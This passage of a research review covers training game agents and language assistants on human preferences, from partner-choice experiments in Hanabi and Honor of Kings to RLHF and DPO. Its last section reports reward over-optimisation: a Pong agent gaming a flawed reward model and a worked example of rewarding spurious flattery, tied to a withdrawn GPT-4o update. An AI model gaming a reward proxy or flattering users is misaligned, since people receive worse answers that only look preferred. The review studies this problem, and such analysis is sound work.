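If the U scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers X is 50%. If X's U score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. The researchers calculated U from measurements of each round, including the person's score, the agent's score, the gap between the two, and the number of "steals", in which the agent caught a target that the person had marked first. They used the model to estimate the weight of each measurement.

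Steals greatly reduced people's preference for an agent when there were few targets. The evidence for this effect was weak when there were many, perhaps because losing one target then matters less. A large gap between the two players' scores also reduced preference for an agent in both conditions, more clearly with many targets. People seemed to mind falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. The researchers conclude that people are averse to inequality and want to make a meaningful contribution to the team.

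The results for Delay give some reason to doubt that people were drawn mainly to equal scores. The researchers designed its pauses to bring its performance closer to the person's, and with few targets people scored more alongside it than alongside any other agent. Yet people who met both Delay and Omit chose Omit 77% of the time with few targets and 65% with many. A partner that pauses to even up the scores may seem slow. People may dislike a large score gap mainly because it tends to come with an agent that gets in their way, although the gap did have an effect separate from steals in the model.

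The evidence that neither player's score predicted the choice is also inconclusive. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with an effect and without one. They counted a value above 3 as evidence for an effect and a value below one third as evidence against it. The four values for the human and agent scores, two for each target limit, lay between 0.77 and 1.43, which is evidence for neither. The estimates were uncertain enough that score could still have had a sizeable effect, especially when there were few targets. The score gap is also calculated from the two scores, so the effects of all three are hard to tell apart.

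### What consideration costs in points

Taking the person's intentions into account lowered the team's score little or not at all. With few targets, teams with Ignorant scored highest and teams with Omit came close behind. With many targets, teams with Omit scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. In both conditions, Ignorant scored more points than any other agent, and its human partner scored the fewest. Omit scored fewer points than Ignorant, but its partner scored more, by roughly the same amount.

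Agents that held back further reduced the team's score more. People scored the most alongside Delay and Divide when targets were scarce, and alongside Bottom-Feeder when targets were plentiful, but these agents gave up valuable targets or time that the person couldn't always use. Mayer and colleagues recommend only Ignorant and Omit when the team's score is the priority.

Bottom-Feeder's results suggest that people notice when consideration becomes wasteful. With up to 5 targets, it had few to choose from, so it behaved much like Omit, and people liked it about as much. With up to 15, it spent its time on targets that a good player would ignore. Participants then rated it less competent than every other agent, including Ignorant, and 84% of those who also met Omit preferred Omit. People were therefore less likely to prefer a partner whose strategy no longer made sense, even though the competence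 rating added little to the predictions.

### Blunders that people can see

In Hanabi, a partner's mistake wastes a resource both players need. Siu and colleagues focused on moves a player can recognize as bad from the hints and visible cards, such as discarding a card known to be playable or playing one known to be unplayable. Game theorists call such a move dominated, meaning that another available move is at least as good whatever happens.

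Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each was practice. Participants then rated each agent on statements about teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers added these ratings into a teamwork rating with a stated range of 0 to 35. Participants earned $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score.

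The game screen also had a button for marking the partner's last move as questionable. The researchers deliberately gave no examples, so participants decided for themselves what counted. In 43% of the clicks that followed a play, the agent had played a card known to be unplayable. In 13% of the clicks that followed a discard, it had thrown away a card known to be playable. Such moves are rare when the agents play with one another. Apart from RandomBot, which chose its moves at random, none discarded known playable cards on more than about 0.5% of moves.

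This is fairly direct evidence that people notice obvious blunders, because each click refers to a specific move. But the other 87% of the clicks after discards were about something else. Many may have been about moves that broke a convention or ignored a hint, as in the complaints from the 2021 experiment. Whether such a move counts as a blunder depends on the player, so these blunders are much harder to define in code.

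Siu and colleagues also compared each agent's teamwork ratings with how often it blundered. Leaving out RandomBot, they estimate that each percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards known playable cards goes with a 9-point drop in its rating. For playing such cards, which is a good move, they report a rise of only 1.2 points per percentage point. They suggest that people give bad events more weight than good ones.

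This comparison is misleading in two ways. The 1.2 comes from the analysis that includes RandomBot, and the figure without it is 0.6. The two behaviours also vary over very different ranges. Among the other seven agents, the bad discards ranged from about 0% to 0.5% of moves, so a full percentage point is twice the difference between the best and worst of them. The good plays ranged from 6.7% to 13.1%. Across those actual ranges, the estimates come to:

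bad discards: 0.5 × 9.0 ≈ 4.5 points lost

good plays: 6.4 × 0.64 ≈ 4.1 points gained

A single bad discard may well hurt more than a single good play helps, but the two behaviours are associated with overall rating differences of about the same size.

### Eight agents and one outlier

The same study offers the widest test of whether score predicts how people rate a teammate. The table gives the correlation of several measurements with the teamwork rating, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. All except the score with people come from games between programs:

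| Measurement | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated programs | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Diversity of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Discarding known playable cards | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing known unplayable cards | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
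| Playing known playable cards | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. The team's actual score with a person accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings with RandomBot included and 4% without it. These shares are low partly because individual ratings are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. RandomBot averaged about 1 point out of 25 with a copy of itself, and it is obvious without a survey that people dislike such a partner, so the figures without it are more relevant to a developer choosing between competent agents.

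The results are particularly disappointing for scores with unrelated programs, which researchers had hoped could substitute for tests with people. The two agents with the highest such scores, trained with Other-Play and a related method, received low ratings. Some of the highest ratings went to versions of OBL, the learned agent that does so well with copies of itself. Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that people clearly preferred the rule-based SmartBot to the learned Other-Play agent, but the OBL ratings show that people can also prefer a learned agent.

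The newer study is less clear on how SmartBot and Other-Play compare. Siu and colleagues call the two ratings "comparable" and say this largely supports the earlier result, although that was a clear win for SmartBot. They then single out Other-Play's rating as low. The study is therefore poor evidence for either a tie or a repeat of the 2021 preference for SmartBot.

Action diversity shows how much one agent can affect these correlations. The measure is an entropy, which is normally calculated as

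H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is how often the agent takes action a. An agent that discards on every turn scores 0. A two-player Hanabi game has 20 possible actions, so an agent that used them all equally often would score ln 20 ≈ 3.0. RandomBot came closest, at 2.91, and also had the lowest teamwork rating. With RandomBot in the data, diversity has a slight negative correlation with the rating. Without it, the correlation is 0.30, among the strongest in the study.

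Siu and colleagues suggest that people may like partners who vary their actions. But the three most varied agents after RandomBot were all versions of OBL, so people may have liked something else about OBL, such as how it used hints, rather than its variety.

The correlation for playing unplayable cards is also misleading. With all eight agents included, those that made this blunder more often received higher ratings, even though people clicked the button after such moves. The positive correlation seems to arise because RandomBot had a low rate of this blunder, since it usually lost so early that it had few chances to play a card it knew was unplayable.

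Having hundreds of participants doesn't solve this problem. The study collected 482 agent ratings, two from each person, but a measurement taken from games between programs has only one value per agent, so there are at most eight values, or seven without RandomBot. The published p-values are consistent with treating the 482 ratings as independent evidence, which makes the relationships look more certain than they are. A comparison of the eight agents' average ratings with their eight measurements would have needed a correlation above about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging would also have removed much of the noise and raised the correlations, so some might have passed this much stricter test.

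Siu and colleagues propose using their results to help decide how much weight each behaviour should have in a training reward. That would work only if changing the behaviour changed how people felt, which correlations between ready-made agents can't establish. An agent rewarded for varied actions could earn the reward by moving at random, like the worst-rated agent in the study. Avoiding known blunders is safer to reward, because the button clicks separately support it and it rarely conflicts with playing well.

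### Short acquaintance and self-reported reasons

Participants in these experiments spent little time with their partners. In the partner-choice version of Coins, they played for one minute before deciding. In the target game, they had three minutes with each agent at each target limit, and the change of names kept them from using what they had learned. Even the Hanabi players had only four games with each agent. The results therefore describe first impressions, mostly those of Americans playing online with a program they would not play with again.

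Preferences could easily change over a longer period. A colleague who never gets in the way may seem less valuable after a month of finishing nothing, and an agent's odd habits become less annoying once a partner can predict them. Siu and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain in advance why some of its good moves look like blunders. Someone who works with the same agent every day would have time to learn this without an explanation.

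In Coins and the target game, the same person also gave both the preference and the ratings used to predict it. Someone who dislikes an agent for any reason may express that by calling it cold or a poor teammate. In the target game with many targets, one of the best predictors was whether the agent was "fun to play with", which is close to asking whether people would want to play with it again. Ratings predicted 84% of choices with few targets and 81% with many, compared with 62% for scores, steals and other measurements of play. Some of that gap is probably due to ratings that reflected a person's overall preference rather than the specific trait being rated.

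The 62% is itself a modest achievement. If each pair of agents was equally common, Ignorant appeared in four out of every ten comparisons, and with few targets people rejected it 80% of the time. A rule that always predicts the other agent in those comparisons, and tosses a coin in the rest, would be right this often:

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

The measurements of play may therefore have done little more than identify the one agent that ignored its partner.

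In Coins, the agents' identity is a partial check because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Identity explained most of what the ratings explained about people's preferences, so much of the preference came from real differences in how the agents played. A cleaner test of warmth would have one group watch recorded games and rate the agents, then check whether those ratings predict which agents a different group chooses as partners after playing with them.

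## Training game agents to improve a partner's experience

Experiments like those with Coins and the target game suggest what people like in a partner, but someone has to turn those findings into a reward or a set of examples before an agent can train on them. Researchers have worked on four ways of doing this: adding the partner's goals to the agent's reward, giving the partner controls over how the agent behaves, training the agent on a few recordings or comparisons that reveal a preference, and rewarding a measurable behaviour that tends to go with high ratings. This last approach is still only a proposal from Siu and colleagues.

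### Adding the partner's goals to the reward

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained agents for the game Honor of Kings. Two teams of five fight to destroy the crystal in each other's base. The researchers started from Wukong, an existing agent that had been trained to win and plays about as well as the top 1% of players.

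When the researchers asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five goals, a high MVP ("most valuable player") score got more votes than victory. Players also wanted to take part in more team fights, collect more resources and have more highlights, such as defeating several opponents in quick succession. The researchers turned these four personal goals into a reward. For example, defeating an opponent adds 1, being defeated subtracts 1, and a highlight adds 2.

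The agent then trains to increase

J = expected value of (G + α × G_H)

where G is the total of Wukong's original rewards over the rest of the game, G_H is the total of the person's rewards, and α sets how much the person's goals count. Both totals give slightly less weight to later rewards. Gao and colleagues set α to 2.

Training takes far more games than people could play, so a program called JueWu-SL, which learned by imitating play, took the person's place. When the team simply trained an agent on the combined reward, this stand-in did better on its personal goals, but the win rate dropped sharply. The agent had learned to follow the stand-in for the entire game, which helped with fights and highlights but left other work undone. Gao and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit. A good player achieves a lot without help, and the agent is rewarded for those achievements even when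 it does nothing useful.

### Counting only what the agent adds

Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), is meant to credit the agent only with what the person would not have achieved without it. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, the original Wukong agent plays alongside the stand-in and doesn't change. A network learns from these games to predict how much personal reward the stand-in will collect from any state s onward. This prediction, V₀(s), is the baseline.

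In the second stage, the baseline network stays fixed and the agent learns. The gain from an action a is the difference it makes to the person, relative to the baseline:

Δ(s, a) = (expected G_H after action a in state s) − V₀(s)

Another network estimates Δ⁺(s), which is the average gain among only those actions whose gain is above zero. Each action then gets the training signal

A(s, a) + α × [Δ(s, a) − Δ⁺(s)]

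Here A(s, a) is the action's advantage on the original reward, meaning how much better it does than the agent's average from that state. The term in square brackets measures the same thing for the person's goals.

The agent also receives information about the person's recent behaviour, so it can adjust to how they play. Half of the training games used teams of only agents, because practising solely with the stand-in made the agent somewhat worse at winning. The two stages took 12 and 40 hours on a cluster with 288 graphics processors.

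### A baseline that cancels out

Suppose the baseline is 4, the amount the person would collect beside the original agent. The agent being trained has three equally likely actions, after which the person collects 3, 5 or 7. The positive gains over the baseline are 1 and 3, which average 2. An ordinary advantage would instead compare each result with the average result, 5.

| Person collects | Gain over the baseline of 4 | RLHG advantage | Ordinary advantage |
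| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

The two kinds of advantage differ by 1 in every row, and a constant difference has no effect on the average update. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so only the differences between actions matter. If the agent picks actions with a standard softmax, which turns a score for each action into a probability, the expected push on each action's score is

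push = (advantage − average advantage) ÷ 3

The RLHG advantages average −1 and the ordinary ones average 0. Both therefore give pushes of −0.67, 0 and +0.67.

This holds beyond the example. V₀(s) and Δ⁺(s) depend on the state of the game but not on the action the agent picks. If b(s) is any such quantity and π(a|s) is the probability of action a, its contribution to the expected policy gradient is

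Σ π(a|s) × ∇ln π(a|s) × b(s) = b(s) × ∇Σ π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

With exact values, RLHG has the same expected gradient as training directly on the combined reward. The ordinary advantage already subtracts what the person collects on average, so it doesn't reward the agent for that either. The misplaced-credit explanation therefore can't be right when the values are exact.

The two agents nevertheless behaved very differently. Over 10,000 simulated games each, the RLHG agent's win rate fell only slightly below Wukong's, while the other agent's fell far below it. Gao and colleagues used the same personal rewards, shared settings and computing resources for both, and ran five random seeds. The benefit therefore probably comes from how the networks estimate these quantities in practice, or from other details of the training.

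One possibility is that a fixed baseline is easier to learn than an average that keeps changing as the agent improves. Another is that the training algorithm, a version of PPO, limits how much a single update can change the agent, and these limits work differently for positive and negative advantages. Changing the middle action's advantage from 0 to −1 can therefore matter. The shift alone is not an obvious improvement, since in the example it makes the update from a single sampled action noisier, raising the mean squared advantage from 2.67 to 3.67.

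Gao and colleagues don't test these explanations separately. In additional experiments, they vary α and a rule for when the agent should help. Testing an agent with a fixed baseline but no special treatment of positive gains would show which part of the method is responsible.

### Thirty players in Honor of Kings

The game company that provided access to Honor of Kings also recruited the 30 players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, either all Wukong or all RLHG, and didn't know which. The opposing team was always four Wukong agents and the stand-in. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to bring their ability closer to strong human players'. After each match, participants rated their teammates from 1 to 5.

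| Measure | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with RLHG | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with RLHG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in fights | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
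| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

With RLHG teammates, the weaker group did better on all four personal goals than the stronger group did with Wukong. Both groups also rated the RLHG agents more than a point higher overall, despite winning less often with them. Players earned $5 per match plus $2 for a win, so a win rate 5 percentage points lower would have cost a player about 10 cents a match.

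The size of that cost is uncertain. The percentages fit 150 matches per agent in each group. Combining the groups gives 129 wins in 300 matches with Wukong and 115 in 300 with RLHG, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. If the matches are independent, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 300 + 0.383 × 0.617 ÷ 300) ≈ 7.9 percentage points

The true effect could be anywhere from 3 points in RLHG's favour to about 12.5 points against it. Some drop is likely, because the much larger set of simulated games also showed a small one.

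The weaker group of participants rated Wukong 2.03 out of 5 for how reasonable it was, although it plays better than they do. One of the researchers' case studies suggests why. When a participant went for a monster that yields resources, Wukong competed for it and took it. In a similar situation, the RLHG agent left the monster alone.

Participants may also have judged Wukong on help it wasn't trained to give. Before the games, the researchers told all participants that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, and the tutorial explained what those goals were. Hiding the agents' identities doesn't remove this problem. Someone expecting help would naturally see an agent that ignores them as defective, whereas someone told only to win might have minded less.

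The human tests are good evidence that people liked the finished RLHG agent, but not that they liked it because of the gain calculation. The RLHG agent had also practised with a stand-in for a person and received information about its partner's behaviour, whereas Wukong had practised only with other agents. In Overcooked, people preferred an agent that had practised with an imitation of human play over one that scored about as well, so practising with a stand-in may account for some of the improvement here. Nobody played with the agent trained directly on the combined reward, because its win rate was so low.

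Gao and colleagues also tried letting the agent help only when its estimate of the team's position was above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the team won more games, but the stand-in had less success with its personal goals. They propose setting the threshold according to how much a player cares about winning, which would give the player some control over the agent's behavior.

### Letting the partner set the behaviour

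*Controllable Complementarity* puts that choice directly in the player's hands. Its method, Behavior Shaping, starts from the usual Overcooked reward and adds a bonus or penalty for three things the agent itself might do:

reward = deliveries by either chef + ω₁ × (agent's deliveries) + ω₂ × (onions it puts in pots) + ω₃ × (dishes it plates)

At the start of each training game, the computer draws the three weights ω at random from a bell curve centred on 0. The agent can see the weights, so it learns a different way of playing for each combination. If ω₁ is −1, the agent earns 1 − 1 = 0 for delivering a soup itself and 1 when its partner delivers one, so it learns to leave deliveries to the partner. If ω₁ is +1, it earns 2 for delivering a soup itself. After training, a person can change the agent's behaviour by changing the weights, without further training.

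The researchers first checked whether the agent was a good partner without the controls. In short rounds, 59 people compared a self-play agent with the Behavior Shaping agent, whose weights were all set to 0. They delivered more soups with the Behavior Shaping agent and preferred it in four of the five kitchens. Training with random weights seems to have had an effect similar to practicing with varied partners. In the remaining kitchen, one chef supplies ingredients and the other does everything the weights affect, so changing the weights added little useful variety.

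In the second study, 116 people played with three versions of the agent. They could set one version to encourage, discourage or stay neutral about delivering dishes and putting onions in pots. They could see another version's settings but not change them, and the last version's settings were hidden. After three rounds with each version in a kitchen, they chose a partner for a final round. They earned a bonus for each dish, so their choice of partner was a revealed preference.

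In every kitchen, the controllable partner was the most likely choice. The ratings help to separate the effect of control from that of information. Each figure below is the difference from the partner with hidden settings, on a scale with 21 steps, after adjusting for the number of dishes delivered:

| Rating | Settings visible but fixed | Settings under the participant's control |
| --- | --- | --- |
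| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 |

Seeing the partner's settings was enough to make it seem predictable, but people enjoyed it significantly more only when they could change them. Having control raised enjoyment about as much as delivering one more dish, which added 1.23 in the same analysis. Control also raised expectations. People rated any partner lower if they thought it had departed from its settings, and their ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment fell further if they had chosen the settings themselves.

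In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, even where another combination scored as well or better. The researchers take this as a sign that people wanted a predictable partner. People may instead have wanted a job of their own, which would fit the finding in Mayer's target game that they want to make a meaningful contribution. After so few rounds, some may not have known which settings scored best.

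Giving people control over an agent lets them act on their preferences without anyone having to measure those preferences first, but only within the choices on offer. These participants could ask for fewer deliveries, but they couldn't ask the agent to stay out of their way because the researchers had not included that in training. Most people will also tolerate only a few settings, and someone new to a game may not know which ones would help.

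### Learning from a few recordings

An agent could instead learn a preference from data collected in advance. In *Learning Preferences Without Interaction for Cooperative AI*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) address the case where people give only a small amount of preference-related feedback and never play with the agent during training. A few examples cover only a few situations, so an agent that concentrates on them can get worse at cooperating in other situations. Their method alternates between learning the preference from the recorded data and recovering the agent's ability to work with varied partners.

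Ma and colleagues report strong results in Overcooked across diverse "preference styles". Their abstract doesn't specify whether those styles came from real people or from programs. This matters because tests with simulated preferences can show that the algorithm recovers a known target, but not that anyone enjoys playing with the resulting partner.

Two members of that team also worked on an earlier method that used simulated preferences. In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used only ten recorded episodes of each play style. They trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula to score recorded segments higher than segments of the agent's own play. They then subtracted the score that the original agent's actions would have received in the same situations, so that the agent earns the most reward for parts of the style it hasn't learned yet.

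The subtraction resembles the RLHG baseline, but it changes the reward itself. An agent's actions affect which situations it meets later, and therefore what the method subtracts, so the effect may not cancel out.

Liu and colleagues also switched gradually from the old reward to the new one:

reward = (1 − w) × game reward + w × style reward

where w rises from 0 to 1 during training. In one test with a simulated running robot, the recorded style earned a return of about 105 on the original task. Training directly on the reward model left the agent about 105 below that, so it had practically forgotten how to run. With both the subtraction and the gradual switch, the gap was less than 1. Across locomotion tasks and Atari games, the method matched the target style better than the alternatives in 17 of 21 cases.

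The paper refers to human preferences, but neither its locomotion data nor its Atari data included anyone's stated preferences. The locomotion recordings came from programs that the team trained with different reward weights, such as ten times the usual weight on moving forward. For Atari, a clustering algorithm sorted existing recordings into styles.

Even recordings of real people would not be enough to train a better teammate, because people don't necessarily want a partner who plays the way they do. A cautious player might want a bold partner who takes the risks they avoid, but an agent trained on recordings of cautious play would be cautious too.

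### Feedback from someone who is also playing

Asking people to compare examples gets closer to what they want from a partner. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person picks the better of two clips of the agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns from these choices. In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to study this method for human-AI teams. In their setting, the person who judges the clips also takes part in them.

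This creates a problem that doesn't arise when the person only watches. Whether a move by the agent is good depends on what its partner does next, so the agent needs to know how the person plays as well as what they prefer. Bhambri and colleagues vary the situation in two ways. One is the number of different plans the person is willing to follow. The other is the agent's access to the person's actions during training:

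access = episodes in which the agent can ask for the person's actions ÷ all training episodes

The easiest case has a single plan and full access, and the researchers treat its results as a loose upper bound on what such methods can achieve.

The researchers adapted three existing algorithms to simulated driving and to robots whose joints were divided between two controllers. Programs supplied both the "human" actions and the preferences. Performance dropped when the simulated person could follow any of three plans instead of one. It was much worse when the agent had no access to the person's actions and had to assume random ones, and it fell sharply as soon as limited access ran out. Giving the agent full access to a real person's actions would again require people to play during training.

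The paper also includes a study of 20 people in Overcooked, but the study didn't test an agent trained on preferences. Participants either followed a fixed plan or decided for themselves how to work with a helper agent. With a fixed plan, everyone finished, in an average of 46 seconds. When they had to decide, they averaged 1 minute 33 seconds and reported more frustration and mental effort. Only six took the bowl the helper had passed them, and two of them finished the task. All ten who fetched their own bowl finished.

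Using the helper's assistance took more thought than doing the job alone, even though passing someone a bowl looks cooperative. This is a useful warning for anyone who trains an agent to be helpful. It is weaker evidence about whether people prefer a fixed plan, because being told what to do would make almost any short task quicker.

### Goals that nobody listed

All of these methods depend on someone anticipating what will matter to the partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked. A player dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, but an agent trained by fictitious co-play adds onions to the pot anyway, producing a mixed soup worth nothing. The agent had practiced only with partners trained to get the highest score. The paper proposes adding practice partners with preferences of their own, including preferences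 that lower the score.

Recognising what a partner is doing isn't enough to improve their experience. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent that sorts partners into types. During the game, it compares each type's predicted next action with what the partner does and updates its guess, so it can follow a partner who changes strategy halfway through. But its training rewards the team's result, so it learns the most productive response to each type. If tomato soup were worth fewer points, an agent like this could recognise the partner who prefers it, but its training would give it no incentive to help.

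Gao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking players for their goals. The survey offered eight options, including kills, resources and visible information, and players could add others. The reward included only things the game could count, but one participant complained that Wukong teammates left them feeling "isolated and undervalued", which the game does not record. Players may have rated the RLHG agents higher because the agents improved the players' statistics, or because they stayed nearby and seemed to pay attention.

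Those explanations would lead to different training rewards. Researchers could tell them apart by comparing an agent that openly accompanies the player with one that raises the same statistics from elsewhere on the map, for example by weakening opponents before the player reaches them. If people preferred the companion even when the statistics were equal, the four goals would leave out something people enjoy.

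Even the listed goals are harder to serve when a team has more than one human player. Gao and colleagues tested only teams with one human player and left teams with several for future work. An agent can leave a monster to its only human teammate without disappointing anyone, but when two people want the same monster, someone has to decide whose goals matter more.

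## Training language assistants on people's comparisons

The agents in Honor of Kings could train on goals that the game already counts, such as highlights and resources. Conversation has few such goals. For example, no program can count how tactful a letter of condolence is. Developers of language assistants therefore fit a reward model to people's comparisons of drafts, then train the assistant to earn a high predicted reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

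### From backflips to chat

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, which usually took 3 to 5 seconds. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips, although nobody had written a reward for them.

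Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They worked with about 40 contractors in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of many new prompts, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned to predict these.
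3. The assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts and adjusted itself to raise the scores the reward model gave them.

Contractors preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. The researchers also trained copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to these copies 78% and 79% of the time. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

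Part of that advantage came from training on the same kinds of prompts as the test used. It is fairer to compare InstructGPT with the model from step 1, which had seen similar prompts but had only imitated answers. InstructGPT beat that model about 73% of the time, so training on people's comparisons helped a lot. RLHF also lowered scores on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the last step recovered much of the loss without making contractors like the answers less.

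### Fitting the reward model

The reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Mayer and colleagues used to analyse choices between game partners:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

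Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it tries to reduce

loss = −ln(predicted chance of the choice the person made)

If the reward model gave the person's choice a 90% chance, the loss is 0.11. If it gave that choice only a 10% chance, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

Suppose 60% of people choose answer A over answer B. The average loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 60%, which fixes the gap:

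r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

### Raising the reward without drifting too far

A reward model is most dependable on text like the text it learned from. If the assistant's writing changes too much, the predictions may stop meaning anything, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The assistant trains to increase

average of [r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))]

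Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the chance that the assistant gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the chance that the starting model would have given it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The weight β controls how strongly training penalizes this difference.

This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as the starting probability multiplied by e^(r ÷ β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, it comes to

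new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, and β is 0.1, then

new odds = 1 × e^(0.405 ÷ 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7

chance of A = 57.7 ÷ 58.7 ≈ 98%

Training has turned a 60% majority for A into near certainty that the assistant will give A. With β at 1, the assistant would give A exactly 60% of the time. The starting odds also matter. If the starting model gave B 99 times as often as A, the fully trained model would give A only about 37% of the time.

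Whether 98% is a good result depends on why 40% of people chose B. If A is correct and the question was hard to judge, the assistant should nearly always give A. If the choice was a matter of taste, the 40% who prefer B now almost never get it.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) runs the formula backwards. If an ideally trained assistant's probabilities follow from the rewards, then the rewards also follow from the probabilities, and the reward gap between two answers must be

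β × [ln(π(A|x) ÷ π₀(A|x)) − ln(π(B|x) ÷ π₀(B|x))]

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the assistant directly until it predicts people's choices. In the example, it would also settle at 98%. DPO is simpler to run, but it still assumes that one reward per answer can describe everyone's choices.

### When opposite preferences look like indifference

Suppose answer A to a programming question is bare code and answer B is the same code with a long explanation. Half of the users are experts who choose A 90% of the time. The other half are beginners who choose B 90% of the time. Across everyone, the share choosing A is

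0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

The reward gap is therefore ln 1 = 0, the same as if every user had chosen at random. The assistant keeps its starting odds between the two answers, and if those were equal, it gives each person the less suitable answer half the time.

A small change in who supplies the comparisons then has a large effect. If 55% of raters are experts, the share choosing A rises to 54%. The reward gap is only 0.16, which makes raters look nearly indifferent, although nobody in either group is. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the assistant now gives bare code 83% of the time.

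The InstructGPT data show little sign of such a split, but one could easily go undetected. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers also divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the remaining group. This small drop shows that the models had learned more than particular people's habits. But if every group contained both experts and beginners, a reward model that averaged their preferences would do about equally well on all five. The contractors had also passed a screening test, so they were probably more alike than the public. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits the model to this specific group's preferences, not to human values in general.

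### When a higher reward makes answers worse

Even if everyone agreed, the reward model would still be a proxy with mistakes that the assistant could exploit. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the tennis-like video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model sometimes learned to penalise losing points but not to reward scoring them. The agent then kept the ball in play in extremely long, repetitive volleys. Researchers call this over-optimisation, because training against the reward model helped up to a point and then did harm.

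*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that makes the process easy to follow. A model can give three answers, with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It starts by giving the worst one only 2% of the time and each of the others 49% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score for something irrelevant. That could be flattery, for instance, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. If the spurious score is 1 for the worst answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the fully trained model then gives:

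| Penalty weight β | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 53% | 44% | 2% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Optimizing lightly against the reward model helps because the model ranks the two common answers correctly, but optimizing harder finds the rare answer that it gets wrong. Testing the reward model on typical answers would have revealed little of this problem because the bad answer rarely appeared.

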